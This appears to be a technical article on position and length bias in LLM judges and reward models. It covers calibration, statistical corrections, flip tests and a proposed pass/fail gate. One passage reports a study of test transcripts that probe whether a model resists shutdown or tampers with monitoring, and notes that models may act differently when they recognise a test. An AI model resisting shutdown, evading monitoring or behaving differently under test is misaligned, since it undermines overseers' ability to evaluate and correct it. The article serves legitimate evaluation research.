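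For each sample pair, the method records the probability of A in three presentations. The first is the ordinary prompt. In the second, the two lines change places but each answer keeps its letter, so the corrected probability should stay the same. In the third, the answers change places under fixed letters, as in the flip test, so the corrected probabilities in the first and third presentations should add up to 1. The method fits a correction function that satisfies these conditions as closely as possible and never reverses the order of two probabilities. If an evaluator gives A a probability of 0.90 when A labels answer *a* and 0.80 when it labels answer *b*, the function can map 0.90 to a value above 0.5 and 0.80 to a value below it.

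A function that converts every probability to 0.5 would satisfy both conditions. To prevent this, Li and colleagues add a term that rewards a gap between the corrected values for the two orders. The term can't help with a collapsed evaluator. If the observed probability is 0.99 in both orders, the function has to give both orders the same value, and the best value is 0.5.

Li and colleagues compared their method with a prompt that told the judge to avoid position bias, ignore length and not favour particular letters. They measured agreement between presentations with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. These are averages over three benchmarks:

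| Judge | No correction | Instruction in the prompt | *CalibraEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.252 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.276 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.287 | 0.159 | 0.357 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.407 | 0.350 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.785 |

*CalibraEval* improved agreement for every judge, though only slightly for GPT-4o. Its effect on accuracy was smaller. ChatGPT's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 65.3 to 67.1 per cent. Li and colleagues fitted the function to the same pairs they tested it on, so it may perform worse on new pairs. A function fitted to one task could also make results worse on another where the judge favours the opposite slot.

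The instruction lowered agreement for five of the six judges. It covered length and letters as well as position, so the table doesn't show which part caused the drop. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, also found that, in one setup, an instruction to avoid position bias increased it. These are older models, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better, but a developer who adds one should run the flip test before and after.

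### Correcting the statistics

A developer with many verdicts can instead fit a model that includes an order term, then subtract that term. In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues use one order term per judge, which a developer can estimate by averaging the order effect across many swapped pairs. Later comparisons then need to be run in only one order.

Suppose the estimated order part is 1.8, and a new pair has log-odds of 2.3 in favour of the first slot. Subtracting 1.8 leaves 0.5, so the first candidate wins. But if the true order part for this pair is 2.6, the content part is −0.3 and the correction picks the wrong candidate. The method therefore works only if the order part is similar for all pairs, and a developer should check this again on each new task. For an evaluator that gives the same log-odds on every pair, the subtraction leaves zero, as averaging does.

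It is tempting to remove a preference for long or elaborate answers in the same way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that ordinary comparisons can't support this. They consider a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for presentation:

log-odds that *a* wins = (quality of *a* − quality of *b*) + c × (x of *a* − x of *b*) + order term

Here x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one with log-odds of 0.8 after correction for order. The two answers may be equally good with c equal to 0.8, or the elaborate one may be better by 0.8 with c equal to zero. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so more comparisons can't decide between the two explanations.

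The order term can be separated from quality because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another. An answer's wording stays the same across comparisons, so they can't separate its quality from the appeal of its presentation.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing c did not measurably change how well the model fitted the data, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Statistical software will still report a value for c, but that value comes from an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

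When that assumption is true, the correction can work well. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to quality, and asked which five were best. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the share of the true best five that the method found rose from 0.50 to 0.82. With a simulated unbiased judge, it fell from 0.86 to 0.79, because the model estimated a preference that wasn't there. The correction also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar. The benefit shrinks as the correlation between elaboration and real quality grows, and it became a loss at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

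Xu and colleagues offer two ways to supply the missing information. One is to get trusted quality labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten labelled answers, this check never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 simulated or repeated decisions, although Xu and colleagues put the upper bound on the error rate at 6 per cent.

The other is to write the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version and include both in the comparisons. The two versions have the same quality value, so any consistent preference between them must come from the presentation. Like the flip test, which changes only the order of the answers, this method changes only the wording. It requires control over how the answers are written, which a developer has when building a test set but usually not when analysing existing comparisons.

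## Should the test be compulsory, and where in the work it belongs

A joint comparer should have to pass a flip test before anyone relies on its verdicts, but the test need only cover a fixed sample of pairs. Most objections to a compulsory test are about running every comparison twice.

### The case for a requirement

The test takes little work. Swap consistency needs no labels, so a team can measure it on a new task before annotating any pairs, and a few dozen pairs are enough to expose complete collapse. The harm from an undetected fault is large by comparison, because it affects every model trained on the evaluator's rewards and every ranking built from its verdicts.

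Trained evaluators can come close to ignoring content on a whole benchmark. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested reward models with each pair in the dataset's original order, with every pair reversed, and with the order chosen at random. On PPE-IFEval, a set of instruction-following pairs, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model RRM-7B was 75.8 per cent in one setting and 29.6 per cent in another, a gap of 46.2 points. The two settings must be the original and reversed orders, because a random order should give roughly the average of those two. The accuracies add up to 105.4, so if there were no ties, the share of pairs that RRM-7B got right in both orders was only 5.4 points larger than the share it got wrong in both. A team that tested only one order would have seen either a fairly good evaluator or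 one far worse than chance, depending on the order.

### An order effect in a safety measurement

Order has also distorted a measurement used in AI safety. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so researchers want test conversations that look like real use. One measure of this is the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model picks a test transcript as more realistic than a transcript from real use.

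In a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Menon checked this measure with two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five artificial transcripts tested whether a model resists shutdown, and five tested whether it tampers with monitoring. Menon compared each transcript with the same ten real conversations, three times in each order, for 300 comparisons per scenario.

Both judges found the artificial transcripts more realistic when they came second. The win rate differed between the two positions by 30 to 43 points for Sonnet and by 7 to 9 points for Opus. With Sonnet as the judge, a study that always put the test transcript second would have overstated the balanced win rate by at least 15 points. A developer might then trust a safety test that the tested model can easily recognise.

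Balancing the order didn't settle how realistic the artificial transcripts were. Averaged over both orders, they won 28 to 45 per cent of comparisons when Sonnet judged and 4.4 to 7 per cent when Opus did. But when the same judges rated each transcript alone from 0 to 10, no artificial transcript had a higher average than any real one, which implies a win rate of zero. A flip test would have caught the order effect but missed this disagreement between comparisons and ratings. The study is small and both judges come from one company, so the size of the effect may well be different elsewhere.

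### Three objections and a cheaper design

The first objection is that the test adds evaluator calls. For a job of 10,000 comparisons, running every pair in both orders adds 10,000 calls, while reversing a random 200 adds 200, or 2 per cent. Using a separate fixed set of 200 pairs makes checkpoints easier to compare, but both orders are then extra, which adds 400 calls, or 4 per cent. The share is much smaller in reinforcement learning. If each of 64,000 prompts gets eight answers and the evaluator compares every pair of answers to a prompt once, it makes about 1.8 million comparisons, and 400 calls add 0.02 per cent.

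Running every pair in both orders can also make the verdicts worse. *Judging the Judges* (2026), the study of bias mitigation, did this and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On MT-Bench, this raised Gemini Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points and made no significant difference for three other models. On the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following, it lowered agreement for every model, by 3 to 13 points, because ties replaced correct verdicts. Testing only a sample avoids this problem because it doesn't change any verdicts.

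Scalar scorers are a reasonable exception because they pass the flip test by construction. For them, the rule should instead require the spread of scores within pairs, which needs no second run. Sending about 20 swapped pairs through the complete system once is still worth doing, to catch bugs in the surrounding code.

A more serious objection is that a useful evaluator may flip on many close pairs, and so would fail a single threshold applied to all pairs. Results on pairs with an obvious winner should therefore determine whether the evaluator passes, and results on ordinary pairs should determine only whether it can run in one order or needs both.

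### Present practice

Singh and colleagues call evaluating judges in both orders "standard practice", but a brief search found no technical standard, conference or journal that requires the test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice and, if the verdict flips, declaring a tie or asking a human.

Benchmarks that run both orders score the results differently. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs all 350 pairs in both orders. A judge is correct on a pair if it picks the right answer twice, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. Without ties, the chance level is therefore 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in a single-order test. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) uses both orders in a tournament between several answers to one question. An answer that wins both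 times gets one point, and if the verdict flips, each answer gets half a point.

In five of its six domains, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evaluators can find the one correct answer out of four. It tests a generative judge in two ways and reports the better result. In the first, the judge sees all four answers in a single prompt and picks the best. In the second, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a tie for the highest rating earns partial credit, down to a quarter of a point when all four tie. A judge that gives every answer the same rating therefore scores 25 per cent, the same as guessing. The rules for the single prompt don't require a repeat with the answers in a different order. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses the benchmark, shuffles the four answers. A stricter version would rotate them through four prompts, so that each answer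 appears once in each position.

Microsoft's evaluation tool Vally runs both orders by default. According to *Grader*, the documentation for its pairwise comparisons, the tool merges the two results with a consistency check and treats "A" in both orders as a strong signal. "A" must mean the candidate here, not the slot letter.

Phoenix, an evaluation tool from Arize, normally judges each example in one randomly chosen order. Arize derives the random seed from the input, so the same example always appears in the same order and repeating the evaluation won't cancel the bias on it. Phoenix records whether it swapped the candidates, so a developer can compare win rates between the two orders without extra calls. For high-stakes work, Arize suggests a variant that calls the judge twice and names a winner only when both calls agree.

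Randomising once is also common in training. *RankBuffer* (2026), a study of ranking-based rewards, sets the order with a formula that depends on the query, the training step and the candidates. Some systems don't control for order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that shows its judge the candidate solutions in the same order on all three runs, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

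These procedures give very different results for a comparer that always answers "first":

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, and both-order accuracy | 0% |
| *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* | Every answer gets the same number of points |
| Arize, two calls | No winner on any pair |
| Arize, one random order | Win rate of about 50% |
| Malik and colleagues, one prompt with shuffled answers | About 25% |
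| *RankBuffer* | Rewards that depend on the shuffle |

The last three rows are the dangerous ones, because nothing in the output points to the order of the candidates.

### A gate with three outcomes

A team could turn this into a rule with a sample of 200 pairs. Forty have an obvious winner, established independently of the evaluator, and the longer answer wins in half of them. The other 160 are ordinary pairs from the intended task and need no labels. The team runs the evaluator on all 200 pairs in both orders. The thresholds below are judgements, not established values, and a team with more at stake should raise them.

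On the 40 obvious pairs, the measure is both-order accuracy, and invalid outputs count as wrong.

| Pairs right in both orders, of 40 | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 37 or more | Pass | Use the evaluator, in one order or both as the ordinary pairs indicate |
| 28 to 36 | Inconclusive | Test a second sample, of a size fixed in advance, and don't use the evaluator as a reward yet |
| 27 or fewer | Fail | Look for a fault in the training data or the code |

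The cut-offs are based on whether the true rate is above 80 per cent. At 37 pairs, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is above 80 per cent, and at 27 the upper bound is below it. An evaluator with a true rate of 95 per cent would pass about 86 per cent of the time and almost never fail.

The inconclusive outcome follows a similar gate that Rane (2026) built in *Exact on Paper* for changes to the software that runs a language model. That gate fails a change only when the evidence puts its effect clearly above a set tolerance. In one trial it failed an unchanged configuration, because the estimate of ordinary noise came from a single pair of runs. Pairs of identical runs differed on 25 to 62 of 3,380 items, so Rane recommends at least three runs. If an evaluator samples its verdicts, a team should likewise repeat the same order several times before blaming position for an inconclusive result.

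The team measures swap consistency on the 160 ordinary pairs. If at least 122 (76 per cent) are consistent, the lower bound is above 70 per cent and a single randomised order is reasonable, provided that the evaluator isn't just declaring ties. If fewer are consistent, the team should run both orders and average the log-odds. The 70 per cent threshold is the least certain number in the gate, because consistency depends heavily on how close the two items in each pair are.

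The gate belongs at several points in the work:

- **Each checkpoint that someone might use.** Choosing among many checkpoints makes a lucky pass more likely. If 20 checkpoints each had a true rate of 80 per cent and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 44 per cent. The final choice therefore needs a fresh sample.
- **Each new domain.** In more than 150,000 evaluations by Shi and colleagues, covering 15 judges and 22 tasks, position bias varied significantly from task to task.
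- **Each change of the underlying model.** On pairs of news summaries, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38.
- **Each new generation of models to be judged.** The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on answers from weaker models all had lower both-order accuracy on answers from stronger ones.
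- **Before any use as a reward.** Once reinforcement learning has started, the trained model absorbs the evaluator's faults, and fixing the evaluator afterwards doesn't remove them.

The record of each run should identify the checkpoint, the prompt template, the decoding settings and the pairs. If it also contains the log-odds and every output, including invalid ones, a later team can recompute any of the measures without rerunning the evaluator.

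The gate is useful only if a failure changes what the team does. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes training models to review scientific papers and write rebuttals. When the researchers swapped the reviews in each pair and repeated the trials, their judge's preferences changed with the order and from one run to the next. They then excluded language-model judges from the training reward and the evaluation.
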